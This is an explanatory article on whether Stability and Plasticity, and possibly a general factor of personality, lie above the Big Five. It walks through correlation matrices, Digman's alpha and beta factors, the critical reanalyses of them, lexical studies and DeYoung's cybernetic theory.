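# Stability and Plasticity: The Two Proposed Factors Between the Big Five and a General Factor of Personality

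## The Big Five, their correlations and what a higher-order factor claims

The Big Five are five broad dimensions of personality: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism and Openness/Intellect. Psychologists arrived at them by collecting the adjectives people use to describe one another and finding which adjectives had correlated ratings. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007), in *Between Facets and Domains*, call the result the most widely used classification system for personality traits. Scores on the five correlate with one another, modestly but regularly, and since the late 1990s psychologists have argued over whether those correlations reflect still broader traits. Some propose two traits above the five, called Stability and Plasticity, and some add a single general factor of personality above those. Others think no such broader traits exist.

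The wording of the Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire, shows roughly what each trait covers. Extraversion (E) runs from quiet and reserved to talkative, outgoing and assertive. Agreeableness (A) runs from rude and cold to considerate, trusting and cooperative. Conscientiousness (C) runs from careless, lazy and disorganised to thorough, reliable and efficient. Neuroticism (N) is the tendency to be tense, moody and worried; researchers often reverse it and call the calm end Emotional Stability. Openness/Intellect (O) includes curiosity, inventiveness, imagination and an interest in art.

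Openness/Intellect has a double name because researchers disagreed about how to interpret the trait. Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, called the disagreement "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". DeYoung and colleagues later treated Openness (imagination, aesthetics) and Intellect (quickness, ideas) as two halves of one domain. They also point out that, once Neuroticism is reversed, the high end of all five traits is socially desirable. This matters when people rate themselves or someone they like, because they may favor the desirable end of every trait.

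### Correlations, factors and loadings

A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures go together across people. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of measures. The Big Five traits form ten pairs, so the dispute about what higher-order factors, if any, lie above them starts from ten correlations.

A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher posits to explain why measures correlate. A loading is the strength of one measure's link to the factor, also from -1 to 1. Suppose two questionnaire scales each load .5 on the same factor and have nothing else in common. If the scores and the factor are standardized, so that one unit is one standard deviation, each scale score is half the person's standing on the factor plus a remainder specific to that scale. The remainders are unrelated, so the scores correlate only through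 the factor, and their correlation is the product of the loadings, .5 × .5 = .25. Loadings of .8 and .6 would give .48.

Inferring loadings from correlations is harder than the reverse. A correlation of .25 fits loadings of .5 and .5, but it fits .3 and .83 about as well. Only a set of correlations can determine the loadings, and those correlations can be inconsistent with the factor only if they outnumber the loadings.

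A higher-order factor applies the same idea with the traits themselves as the measures, and is meant to explain why the traits correlate. A metatrait is a higher-order factor directly above the Big Five.

### Why the five once looked independent

Many psychologists learned that the Big Five are independent of each other, partly because of a step in factor analysis called rotation. Researchers first find how many dimensions are needed to reproduce the correlations among a large set of items. Any set of axes through that space reproduces the correlations equally well, just as a map is equally accurate whichever way its grid lines run. Researchers therefore rotate the axes until each item lies close to one of them, which makes the factors easier to name.

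An orthogonal rotation keeps the axes at right angles, which fixes the correlations between factors at exactly zero. An oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate. Varimax, long the usual choice, is orthogonal. Tupes and Christal, whose 1961 report was among the first to find five factors, used an orthogonal rotation throughout. As *Revisiting Tupes and Christal (1961)* (2023) recounts, they reanalysed eight existing datasets to see whether the same method would recover the same factors from different raters and different people. This was a good test of whether five factors recur, but it could not have shown that the factors correlate, because the method set their correlations to zero. Digman (1997), whose paper opened the search for metatraits, made the same complaint about the field in general, arguing that varimax imposes independence on the factors and so cannot show that they are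 independent.

Questionnaire scores for the Big Five can correlate even when the factors were defined to be independent. A researcher normally computes an Extraversion score by adding up the answers to items such as "talkative", "sociable" and "reserved" (reversed), and nothing in the adding forces the total to be unrelated to the Agreeableness total. *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a post on the Replication Index blog by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, argues that the factors were independent by design and that psychologists then treated correlations among scales as findings about the factors. He is right that factors and scales are different, but independence by design is not evidence that the underlying traits are independent.

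The choice of scoring method can even restore independence among the Big Five. *Using Principal Component Scores to Enhance the Validity and Reliability* compared ordinary totals with scores built from a varimax rotation. The rotated scores overlapped less and were more reliable, but they were hardly better at predicting external outcomes.

### Three pictures and ten correlations

The table below shows the ten correlations between the Big Five traits, with Neuroticism reversed so that all of them are positive. A much-used source is van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), *The General Factor of Personality*, a meta-analysis of 212 samples and 144,117 people. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) reprints its matrix with a correction for measurement error, which raises every value. Schimmack's post gives uncorrected matrices from two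 online samples, one that took the Big Five Inventory and one that took the IPIP-100, a set of 100 items from a public pool.

| Pair of traits | Metatrait the pair would share | Meta-analysis | Big Five Inventory | IPIP-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Stability | .43 | .25 | .20 |
| A and Emotional Stability | Stability | .36 | .28 | .13 |
| C and Emotional Stability | Stability | .43 | .23 | .17 |
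| E and O | Plasticity | .43 | .18 | .13 |
| E and Emotional Stability | none | .36 | .26 | .21 |
| E and C | none | .29 | .18 | .11 |
| E and A | none | .26 | .16 | .27 |
| O and A | none | .21 | .08 | .17 |
| O and C | none | .20 | .07 | .14 |
| O and Emotional Stability | none | .17 | .11 | .16 |

If nothing lies above the five, the ten correlations among the traits themselves are zero. The scales can still correlate, but only because of how people measure the traits. In *Higher-order factors of personality*, Ashton, Lee, Goldberg and colleagues (2009) showed that items which blend two independent traits can produce such correlations. For instance, "adventurous" may reflect both Extraversion and Openness, so an Extraversion scale that includes it will pick up some Openness. On this view, there is no reason for the ten correlations between scales to keep the same pattern across questionnaires.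 Goldberg held a similar view in 1993, placing the Big Five at the highest level that still describes behaviour, with only general evaluation, good against bad, above them.

With two metatraits, four of the ten correlations should be the largest: the three among Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability, and the one between Extraversion and Openness. If the metatraits are uncorrelated, the other six should be zero. If they correlate positively, the six should be positive but smaller than the four, because each is the product of two loadings and the correlation between the metatraits. For example, loadings of .7 and .6 with a metatrait correlation of .3 would give about .13, compared with .42 for two traits under the same metatrait.

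The meta-analysis fits the correlated version fairly well. The four pairs of traits within the same factor have an average correlation of .41, and the six pairs that cross factors average .25, although Extraversion and Emotional Stability, at .36, correlate as strongly as one of the Stability pairs. In the Big Five Inventory sample, the averages are about .24 and .14. In the IPIP-100 sample, they are .16 and .18, the opposite order from what the model predicts.

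Under the product rule, Stability loadings of .60 for Agreeableness, .72 for Conscientiousness and .60 for Emotional Stability exactly reproduce the three correlations among these traits in the meta-analysis. This fit is weak evidence for the factor, since three loadings can usually be found to fit any three positive correlations. Plasticity has only two traits and one correlation, so many pairs of loadings fit equally well. For example, .66 times .66 gives .43, and so does .9 times .48. Only the weaker correlations between Plasticity traits and Stability traits can help to choose between such pairs.

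With a single general factor, all ten correlations among the Big Five are positive, and each is the product of the two traits' loadings, with no extra correlation within the Stability or Plasticity group. According to Van der Linden and colleagues (2017), if the factor is a real trait, a person who scores high on it will also score relatively high on all five.

The single-factor explanation can be tested by hand. If one factor produced all the correlations, the A–C correlation times the E–O correlation should equal the A–E correlation times the C–O correlation, because both would be the product of the same four loadings, those of A, C, E and O. The two results are .18 and .05 in the meta-analysis and .045 and .011 in the Big Five Inventory sample, so a general factor alone fits neither. In the IPIP-100 sample they are .026 and .038, which one factor could plausibly have produced.

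Few advocates of the general factor treat it as the only factor above the Big Five, though. Musek's *Dimensional Structure of Personality and Beyond* (2017) describes a pyramid with the general factor at the top, followed by the two metatraits, the Big Five, narrower traits and single items. In the companion chapter, *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), Musek tested several arrangements on 21 datasets, using a fit index that runs from 0, no better than assuming that the traits are unrelated, to 1, a perfect reproduction of the correlations. Which arrangement fit better depended on the data. In a sample of 51,410 people, one general factor scored .928 and two correlated metatraits .927, while in data pooled from four questionnaires the scores were .782 and .978.

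The correlations between the Big Five scales are themselves the evidence against treating the scales as uncorrelated. Musek reports that a model with five uncorrelated traits fits extremely badly, with a fit index of about 0, but the index uses that model as its zero point, so the model would score 0 on any data.

Musek's table also gives a single line of results for two models, one with two correlated metatraits and one with a general factor above them. Their fit is the same because the ten correlations among the Big Five cannot distinguish them. The general factor has two loadings but only one correlation between the metatraits to explain, so infinitely many pairs of loadings fit equally well. Such data can therefore show that the metatraits correlate, but not that a general factor explains the correlation.

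Extracting a factor doesn't show that it exists, because the software returns as many factors as the researcher requests. *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* analyzed the same five scales twice. With two dimensions extracted, Neuroticism, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness loaded on one (absolute loadings of .82, .75 and .64), and Openness and Extraversion loaded on the other (.85 and .69). With only one extracted, all five scales loaded on it, though Openness had the weakest loading at .26.

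### Pattern, people and cause

Several disputes run together in this literature, and it helps to take them one at a time.

The most basic question is whether the ten correlations cluster as the two metatraits require. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) regard it as well established that the traits correlate, and say the debate is about what the correlations mean. The traits do correlate, but the IPIP-100 figures suggest that the clustering is less well established. Park, Wiernik, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Analytic Five-Factor Model Personality Intercorrelations*, compared 44 meta-analytic matrices and found that they differed mainly in whether people rated themselves or were rated by someone else, and in which questionnaire was used. The differences were large enough that the choice of matrix could substantively change a study's conclusions.

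Even if the clusters exist, they might be in the ratings and not in the people. An informant is anyone who rates a person, including the person himself. Some informants are harsh, while others are generous and rate every trait closer to its desirable end. Across many informants this tendency, known as halo, makes all the scales correlate even if the traits do not. *Substance and Artifact in the Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five* (McCrae, Jang and colleagues, 2008) sets out two readings of Digman's factors, as heritable parts of personality or as artifacts of evaluative bias. A mixture is also possible, and the answer for the general factor may differ from the answer for the two metatraits.

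Van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2010 that the general factor was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance. Because these ratings do not come from the employees themselves, the result is evidence that the factor reflects more than self-flattery. It is weaker evidence for one general trait, because a composite that includes Conscientiousness could predict job performance through Conscientiousness alone.

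Traits can really correlate in people, and not only in the data, without sharing a single cause. Schimmack gives an example from his own analysis, in which Neuroticism items had some link to Agreeableness. People who are kind by disposition may behave less kindly when they are in a bad mood, and neurotic people are in bad moods more often. One trait then affects behaviour that belongs to another, the two scales correlate, and a factor analysis will summarise the correlation with a higher-order factor that corresponds to no common cause. A metatrait in the causal sense would need genes, or circumstances of upbringing, that shift several of the Big Five together. Schimmack proposes to look for such causes, but concedes that this is difficult because psychologists have had little success in identifying the causes of even one trait.

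## Digman's two factors, alpha and beta

Digman (1997), in *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five*, factor-analysed estimates of the correlations among the Big Five from 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults. He reported that two factors were clearly evident in all 14. Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability loaded mainly on one, which he provisionally called alpha. Extraversion and Intellect (his name for Openness/Intellect) loaded mainly on the other, beta.

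### Fourteen studies, two factors

The last two columns of the table below give Digman's mean loadings, as reprinted in *Take 2 personality factors* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2018). The other columns give the correlations between traits that these loadings imply if alpha and beta are uncorrelated. Each correlation is the product of the two traits' alpha loadings plus the product of their beta loadings. For Extraversion and Intellect, that is .17 × .07 + .60 × .57, or about .35.

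| | A | C | Emotional Stability | E | Intellect | Alpha loading | Beta loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .28 | .38 | .14 | .09 | .57 | .08 |
| C | .28 | – | .34 | .20 | .15 | .47 | .20 |
| Emotional Stability | .38 | .34 | – | .23 | .16 | .64 | .20 |
| E | .14 | .20 | .23 | – | .35 | .17 | .60 |
| Intellect | .09 | .15 | .16 | .35 | – | .07 | .57 |

The correlations follow the pattern the two-factor account predicts. The four between traits of the same factor average .34, and the other six average .16. The gap between the groups is narrow, though, since the weakest of the four is .28 (A with C) and the strongest of the six is .23 (E with Emotional Stability). Each correlation is also an average across studies, so the pattern in individual studies was probably messier.

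Alpha and beta together account for about 26% of the variance in Conscientiousness and 45% in Emotional Stability, with the other three traits in between. Each share is the sum of the trait's two squared loadings. Even if both factors are real, most of the variation in each Big Five trait is specific to that trait.

Digman then moved from exploratory factor analysis, where every trait may load on every factor, to confirmatory factor analysis. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which loadings are zero and then checks how well the remaining ones reproduce the correlations. Digman tested one model for children and adolescents and another for adults, and called the results "generally excellent".

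Cheung (2013), in *Fixed- and random-effects meta-analytic structural equation modeling*, used Digman's 14 matrices as a worked example. In his model, A, C and Emotional Stability load only on alpha, E and Intellect load only on beta, and the two factors may correlate. The model uses six unknowns (five loadings and the correlation between the factors) to explain ten correlations, so the test of fit has four degrees of freedom. All four concern the six weak correlations between alpha traits and beta traits, because the loadings can nearly always be chosen to fit the other four correlations. A good fit therefore means that the six weak correlations are in proportion to one another. It doesn't directly show that the traits form two clusters, which would require the estimated correlation between alpha and beta to be clearly below 1.

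That correlation is probably not small. The average loadings treat alpha and beta as uncorrelated, which is possible only because several traits load modestly on the "wrong" factor, such as Conscientiousness at .20 on beta. The confirmatory model sets those loadings to zero, so only the correlation between the factors can account for the six weak correlations. Working backwards from the table gives one estimate of the factor correlation for each of the six, ranging from about .3 to .6.

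Some of the 14 samples were also small. Cheung reports that they ranged from 70 to 1,040 people and makes the general point that small samples may lack the power to reject a wrong model. With 70 people, the typical chance error in a correlation near zero is about .12, nearly as large as most of the correlations the test depends on.

### Why beta is fragile

Alpha has three traits and beta has two, and this difference causes most of the model's technical trouble. Let *e* and *i* be the loadings of Extraversion and Intellect on beta. Since the correlation between the two traits fixes only the product *e* × *i*, an analyst who wants to separate the loadings has to bring in a trait from the other cluster, such as Agreeableness, with loading *a* on alpha, and the correlation φ between alpha and beta. The model then implies three equations:

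- correlation of E with Intellect = *e* × *i*
- correlation of E with A = *e* × φ × *a*
- correlation of Intellect with A = *i* × φ × *a*

Dividing the last two cancels φ and *a* and leaves *e*/*i*. Combining that ratio with the product gives the squared loading of Extraversion:

*e*² = (E with Intellect) × (E with A) ÷ (Intellect with A)

If alpha and beta are uncorrelated, the last two terms are zero and the formula has no answer. The analyst must then add an assumption, commonly that the two loadings are equal, which would make each about .59 here. That value depends partly on the assumption, not only on the data.

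If alpha and beta do correlate, the formula can be solved, but the result depends on the ratio of two small correlations. With the values in the table, *e* is .74 using Agreeableness, .68 using Conscientiousness and .71 using Emotional Stability, which agree well enough. But if chance lowered the correlation between Intellect and Agreeableness from .09 to .04, an unremarkable shift in a sample of 200, the calculation using Agreeableness would give *e*² = 1.23, so *e* would be about 1.11. A loading above 1 is impossible in this model because the factor would explain more than all of Extraversion's variance and leave a negative amount for everything else. Statisticians call this an improper solution. Estimation software combines the evidence from all three alpha traits, so one stray correlation has less effect than in this example, but all six correlations it relies on are small.

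Beta also depends on a single strong correlation, between E and O. Schimmack's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (Replication Index, 2020) found that this correlation was close to zero and slightly negative, which would leave beta with nothing to explain. Alpha is less vulnerable because its three traits give it three correlations, so if one is low by chance, two remain.

### The same matrices, analysed again

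The most direct challenge to Digman's model was a reanalysis of his own 14 correlation matrices, Mutch's (2005) *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*. After outlining problems in Digman's analyses, Mutch ran what the paper describes as more appropriate ones. For almost all the matrices, the two-factor model gave improper solutions, poor fit, or both. Mutch concluded that the results raised serious doubts about the model.

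Poor fit is stronger evidence against the model than an improper solution. An improper solution may mean that the model is wrong, but a correct model with a two-trait factor can also produce one in a small sample, for the reasons just given. Poor fit means that the six weak correlations are out of proportion with one another by more than the model allows, as they would be if Extraversion had some link to Emotional Stability that did not run through alpha and beta.

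Cheung later had a related problem when combining the 14 studies. The simplest method assumes that the studies share the same true correlations and differ only by chance, but he judged that assumption questionable for Digman's matrices. Splitting the studies into younger and older participants did not resolve the problem, and he chose to interpret only a model in which the true correlations vary from study to study. The estimates for younger participants "are problematic", according to a note beside the code for the two age groups in *Factor Correlation Matrices of Big Five Model from Digman (1997)*, the documentation for the data in his software package.

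After the two reanalyses, Digman's claim that a two-factor model fits the individual studies no longer holds, and neither does the impression of "generally excellent" confirmatory results. His claim about children and adolescents looks weakest, since pooling their studies still gave unreliable estimates. The average pattern he described still holds: A, C and Emotional Stability tend to go together, and so do E and Intellect. Neither reanalysis is evidence against that pattern, and it has also turned up in other data. As De Raad and colleagues recount, DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins replicated the two-factor solution in 2002 and named alpha and beta Stability and Plasticity.

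### Socialization and growth, communion and agency

Digman interpreted alpha as socialization and beta as personal growth. Socialization is a plausible label for the alpha traits, since people who cooperate, keep commitments and control their tempers behave much as parents and teachers hope children will learn to. Personal growth fits beta more loosely, though outgoing and curious people seek out new company and ideas and may develop through them. Both names refer to processes that unfold over years, but Digman's evidence consists of correlations among traits, which shared genes could produce without any influence from upbringing.

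Digman thought that many personality theorists had already considered one or both of his metatraits. The clearest precedent is the psychologist David Bakan's 1966 distinction between agency and communion. De Raad and colleagues describe agency as the individual's striving and differentiation from others, and communion as the need to be part of a larger whole. Digman's alpha is supposed to parallel communion, and his beta is supposed to parallel agency. Robert Hogan similarly distinguished a need for power and control from a need for acceptance and approval, and Wolfe, Lennox and Cutler turned these into "getting ahead" and "getting along".

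The parallel works best at the centre of each factor, where communion is close to Agreeableness (kind, helpful, sympathetic) and agency is close to the assertive side of Extraversion (dynamic, enterprising). It works less well for the other three traits. Emotional Stability has no obvious connection with wanting to belong. Conscientiousness includes keeping one's word to others, which sounds communal, but also efficiency and hard work, which serve individual achievement. The social psychologists Abele and Wojciszke, cited by De Raad and colleagues, found that their agentic factor was related to competence as well as individualism. Competence is at best a part of Intellect, and has little to do with the imagination and interest in art that Openness/Intellect also includes.

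Needs and strivings also differ in kind from the Big Five, because they are motives, whereas the Big Five describe dispositions, meaning how people typically behave. Winter and colleagues, in a 1998 study that De Raad and colleagues cite, argued that traits and motives can't be reduced to each other. Two people might be equally assertive, one because he wants status and the other because he enjoys company. A high beta score would describe both, but only the first is agentic in the sense of Hogan's need for power.

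### Two factors from the words themselves

Other researchers find two factors without going through the Big Five. They start from ratings on a language's words for personality, as the work behind the Big Five did, but extract only two factors. Gerard Saucier and colleagues did this with Greek in 2005. They called one factor Morality or Social Propriety, which ran from considerate, humble and responsible to bad-tempered, gross and disrespectful. The other, Dynamism, ran from dynamic and energetic to gutless, hesitant and boring. In 2014 Saucier and colleagues found support for a similar pair in nine diverse languages and renamed the first factor Social Self-Regulation. They expected the two factors to match several older distinctions, including morality and warmth versus competence, but the data only partly supported this.

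De Raad and colleagues compared such factors with Digman's. They used 11 existing sets of trait words and ratings, two in Italian and one in each of nine other languages, with 7,104 participants in all. They standardized each participant's ratings to remove differences in how much of the rating scale people use, then extracted two components from each set. A component is a weighted sum of the measures, and researchers often use it much as they use a factor. Judging by the words at the extremes of the components, the same pair appeared in all 11 sets. De Raad and colleagues call the pair Affiliation and Dynamism and identify them with alpha and beta.

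They then used two methods to examine how these two components related to the Big Five. First, they correlated the two components in each of the 11 sets with the five components they had extracted from the same words. Second, they merged the 11 sets, keeping the 922 words that occurred in at least two languages. They extracted five components from the merged data and then factored those five into two, as Digman had.

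| Trait | Affiliation, average correlation in 11 sets | Dynamism, average correlation in 11 sets | Affiliation, loading in merged data | Dynamism, loading in merged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .73 | .09 | .71 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness | .53 | .25 | .76 | .30 |
| Emotional Stability | .19 | .37 | .62 | .04 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .72 | .08 | .79 |
| Intellect | .18 | .32 | .14 | .83 |

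The merged data reproduce Digman's pattern closely. After rotating their two components towards Digman's, De Raad and colleagues obtained congruence coefficients of .99 and .95. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. Rotating towards a target makes the match look closer, and a high coefficient is not hard to reach with only five loadings per factor. But the unrotated loadings in the table also follow Digman's pattern.

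Individual sets of words match alpha and beta less well. Agreeableness anchors Affiliation and Extraversion anchors Dynamism in nearly every set, and Conscientiousness usually goes with Agreeableness. Intellect is less consistent. Its correlation with Dynamism averages only .32, although in German it was .73, higher than Extraversion's .56. Emotional Stability departs most from Digman's model. It correlated substantially with Dynamism in five sets and with Affiliation in only two, and in the remaining four it did not correlate above .30 with either.

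The word lists suggest a reason. The negative end of Affiliation includes "short-tempered", "choleric" and "hotheaded", while the negative end of Dynamism includes "insecure", "fearful" and "depressed". Bad temper seems to count against Affiliation and anxiety against Dynamism, though a Neuroticism scale usually contains both. Whether Emotional Stability loads on Affiliation or Dynamism would then depend on which kind of word is more common in a language's list. This fits the merged data, where Emotional Stability is mostly about temper (calm and patient against irritable and quick-tempered) and loads on Affiliation. De Raad and colleagues give a different explanation for the trait's weak role, which could also be true, that everyday vocabulary may have fewer words for it than clinical language does.

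De Raad and colleagues also tested Digman's model with a confirmatory analysis in each of the 11 sets. They used the RMSEA, which measures misfit, and the CFI, which measures how far the model improves on assuming no correlations at all. They counted an RMSEA of .06 or less and a CFI of .95 or more as good. Nine sets had a good RMSEA, but only the German, Polish and Czech sets had a good CFI. The CFI for American English was .86. The two measures probably disagree because the five components in these data were almost uncorrelated, since allowing them to correlate barely changed them. When there is little correlation to explain, a model's misfit can't be large, but the model also can't improve much on assuming no correlations. The good RMSEA values are therefore weak support for alpha and beta.

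Some of the remaining disagreement may be only about where to draw the axes, since rotating them does not change how well two factors reproduce the correlations. De Raad and colleagues suggest that the various pairs of names may partly label the same two dimensions with the axes at different angles. Many words lie between the axes, such as "humble", which blends Agreeableness with introversion. Different angles would explain why alpha and Affiliation look alike in most respects but differ over Emotional Stability, which would sit near one axis or the other depending on the rotation. They would not make agency and communion the same as beta and alpha, because the objection to equating those was about motives.

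The word studies are spread unevenly across the world. Nine of the 11 sets that De Raad and colleagues used are European, and the other two are American English and Filipino. Saucier and colleagues included Chinese, Korean and two African languages, Maasai and Senoufo. The two factors do not always appear. In a 2016 Persian study by Farahani and colleagues, corresponding factors emerged only when the researchers extracted more than two, and in a 2013 study by Singh, Misra and De Raad they apparently did not emerge at all.

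## What Stability and Plasticity are supposed to be

DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, replaced Digman's labels, socialization and personal growth, because they thought the two factors were more likely to be basic tendencies that make some people easier to socialize, or quicker to grow, than others. Their reasons were that genetic differences account for about 40 to 50% of the variation in the Big Five, and that something like the two factors appears very early in life. The evidence for early appearance came from a 1999 study by Abe and Izard, who recorded the facial expressions of 18-month-olds in the strange situation, a standard procedure in which a parent briefly leaves the child. Negative expressions predicted how parents rated the child's Emotional Stability, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness two years later, while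 strong positive expressions predicted Extraversion and Openness.

These reasons are suggestive at best. Each of the five traits could be heritable through its own genes, and what they share could still come from upbringing. The toddler study relied on parents' ratings, which may reflect a halo effect.

### Old categories and new objects

The new names came from Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of neural networks. In 1987 he observed that networks that had learned to sort inputs reliably often collapsed when they were given a new object that combined features of two existing categories. For example, a network that has learned to tell boats from cars might be given an amphibious car. If it revises its categories too readily, it may lose the distinction it had learned, but if it never revises them, it will keep misclassifying such vehicles. Grossberg concluded that a system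 needs two subsystems, one for stability and one for plasticity, to keep its existing categories while learning new ones.

DeYoung and colleagues argued that a complex and changing environment requires people both to stay stable and to adapt to what is new. They also drew on Peterson's earlier work on myth and religion, in which stories from many cultures divide experience into order (what stays constant) and chaos (what is new). They saw Emotional Stability as steadiness of mood, Agreeableness as steadiness in relationships and Conscientiousness as steadiness of purpose, so they called what these traits share Stability. They saw Extraversion as exploring by doing things and meeting people, and Openness as exploring by thinking and imagining, so they called what these two traits share Plasticity.

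The analogy with Grossberg's networks explains why every person needs both capacities, but not why people should differ along two dimensions or why these particular traits should group together. Similarly, every car needs an engine and brakes, but we can't infer from this whether cars with powerful engines have good brakes. We would need data on many cars, just as only the correlations between people's traits can support the two metatraits.

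### Two opposites and four kinds of people

In this theory, the opposite of Stability is instability, and the opposite of Plasticity is rigidity. A person can be high or low on each, even though "stable" and "plastic" sound like opposites in ordinary English.

Suppose four people lose their jobs when a factory closes. The first is stable and plastic. She stays calm, keeps paying the mortgage and decides to train as a nurse, which she had never considered. The second is stable and rigid. He is just as calm and reliable, and he looks for the same job in another factory. He does well if there is one, but if the whole industry has gone, he doesn't know what to do until somebody tells him what people in his position do now. The third is unstable and plastic. She has five business ideas in a week, starts two of them, quarrels with her partner in one and forgets about the other. The fourth is unstable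 and rigid. He is miserable at home, loses his temper with his family and can't bring himself to try anything different.

DeYoung and colleagues were most interested in the second kind of person. They compared him to a rigid neural network, which needs a programmer to step in whenever the input is too new, and suggested that culture acts as the programmer by supplying ready-made rules. This works as long as the culture is healthy, but they speculated that in an unhealthy one, such people might be drawn into nationalism or ethnic prejudice. They borrowed Nietzsche's phrase "neuroses of health" for the condition.

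### Protecting goals and making new ones

DeYoung (2014), in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, developed the two names into a theory of what each trait does. Cybernetics is the study of systems, such as thermostats, that pursue goals and use feedback to correct themselves. In DeYoung's version, a goal becomes active, and the person chooses an action, carries it out, interprets the result and compares it with the goal. If the result falls short, the person tries again, tries something else or gives up. In practice, most of these steps overlap.

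To run this cycle, people draw on goals, on interpretations of how things currently stand, and on strategies for getting from one to the other, all stored in memory. DeYoung defines Stability as the protection of these goals, interpretations and strategies from disruption by impulses. Plasticity is exploration, by which he means the creation of new ones. Each of the Big Five has a narrower job:

| Trait | Function in DeYoung's theory | Metatrait |
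|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from disruption | Stability |
| Agreeableness | Cooperating, and fitting one's goals to other people's | Stability |
| Neuroticism | Responding defensively to uncertainty, threat and punishment | Stability (reversed) |
| Extraversion | Exploring through action and pursuing specific rewards | Plasticity |
| Openness/Intellect | Exploring through thought and engaging with information | Plasticity |

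The theory links the two metatraits to two sides of uncertainty. When events don't go as expected, a person becomes less sure what is happening and what to do, which DeYoung calls psychological entropy. This is threatening because current plans may fail, but also promising because the unknown may contain rewards or useful information. Small surprises need little adjustment. DeYoung's example is a hungry man who finds nothing he wants in the refrigerator and goes to a restaurant instead. But losing a job or a partner can make the goals themselves useless, and only exploration can supply replacements.

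People high in Stability hold on to their long-term goals through such shocks. They resist temptation as well as fear and anger, so DeYoung expects them to be less spontaneous. People high in Plasticity explore even when nothing has gone wrong, and may put a working plan on hold to follow up a minor oddity. Whether this exploration does any harm depends partly on their Stability, since a stable person can explore without abandoning existing plans. DeYoung warns that Plasticity is not neural plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections.

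Conscientiousness has a clear link to protecting goals, but the case for Agreeableness is less straightforward. DeYoung argues that getting on with people requires suppressing disruptive impulses, so the mechanism that restrains moods would support Agreeableness too. He divides Agreeableness into politeness, which he describes as holding back aggressive and norm-breaking impulses, and compassion, which he defines as emotional attachment to others and concern for them. His argument is plausible for politeness but less so for compassion, because a person could have excellent self-control and not care about anyone.

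DeYoung also changed his mind about how the metatraits are related. In 2002 he and his co-authors expected a positive correlation, since stable people have a secure base for exploring and exploration helps people stay stable when circumstances change. In his later theory the two are nearly uncorrelated when measured well. He attributes the correlation in self-ratings to bias, because it usually disappears when several people rate the same person. The definitions of the metatraits are compatible with both positions, so finding either a positive correlation or almost none gives the theory little support. The change also matters for the best-known test of the metatraits.

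### The conformity study

DeYoung and colleagues predicted that stable people would conform more, because anxious, hostile or unreliable people find it harder to meet society's expectations. They expected plastic people to conform less, because they like trying things that society has not approved. The team tested both predictions on 245 university students and 222 people from the area around the University of Toronto.

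All participants rated themselves on a list of adjectives that covers the Big Five. The students also completed the NEO PI-R, a long questionnaire that measures six narrower traits, called facets, within each of the five. The measures of conformity were the Impression Management scale and the Lie scale from Eysenck's Personality Questionnaire. Both cover common misdeeds such as lying, gossiping, cheating and littering. Psychologists devised these scales to catch people who exaggerate their virtues, but DeYoung and colleagues took high scores to reflect mostly honest answers.

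They then fitted a model in which Stability and Plasticity both predict conformity. Each path is the estimated change in conformity, in standard deviations, when one metatrait rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The last two rows of the table follow from the rows above them, because a metatrait's simple correlation with conformity equals its own path plus the other metatrait's path multiplied by the correlation between the two metatraits.

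| | Students (245) | Community (222) |
|---|---|---|
| Path from Stability to conformity | .98 | .69 |
| Path from Plasticity to conformity | -.48 (P < .07) | -.42 (P < .05) |
| Correlation between Stability and Plasticity | .45 | .53 |
| Variance in conformity explained | 76% | 34% |
| Implied correlation of Stability with conformity | .76 | .47 |
| Implied correlation of Plasticity with conformity | -.04 | -.05 |

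The results matched both predictions. The path from Stability to conformity was .98, but a path is not a correlation when the predictors correlate with each other. The implied correlation is .76, which is high but too low to support Schimmack's claim, in Replication Index's *More Madness than Genius* (2022), that Stability and conformity are almost the same thing. DeYoung and colleagues suggested that the extreme path value might be a quirk of the sample.

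The path coefficient makes the Plasticity result look much stronger than it is. Plasticity has almost no simple correlation with conformity in either sample. In the student data, the correlations of the Extraversion and Openness scales with the two conformity scales run from -.13 to .04. The negative path appears because Plasticity correlates with Stability, and Stability correlates strongly with conformity. Given these correlations, people high in Plasticity should conform more than average. They don't, so the model gives Plasticity a negative path. This is called suppression, and it can reflect a real effect. Here, that would mean that of two equally stable people, the one lower in Plasticity conforms more.

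But the size of the suppressed effect depends on the correlation between the metatraits, which DeYoung now attributes mainly to bias. Removing the bias would not necessarily remove the negative path from Plasticity to conformity. If people who flatter themselves also claim never to gossip, the bias raises their conformity scores too, and may hide a real negative link with Plasticity. Whether the negative path remains depends on how much of each score is flattery, which is hard to determine from self-ratings alone.

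When Schimmack added a factor for rating bias to a model of the student data, the Plasticity path shrank to -.064 (95% confidence interval -.389 to .261), which is compatible with no effect or a moderate negative one. The original path was already uncertain in this sample. Its two-tailed P value was .067, so removing the path would be expected to raise chi-square by about 3.4, but the model fit far worse without it, with chi-square rising by 34.35. This tenfold gap suggests an unstable estimate. Extraversion loaded .95 on Plasticity and Openness only .29, so the students' Plasticity was nearly the same as Extraversion.

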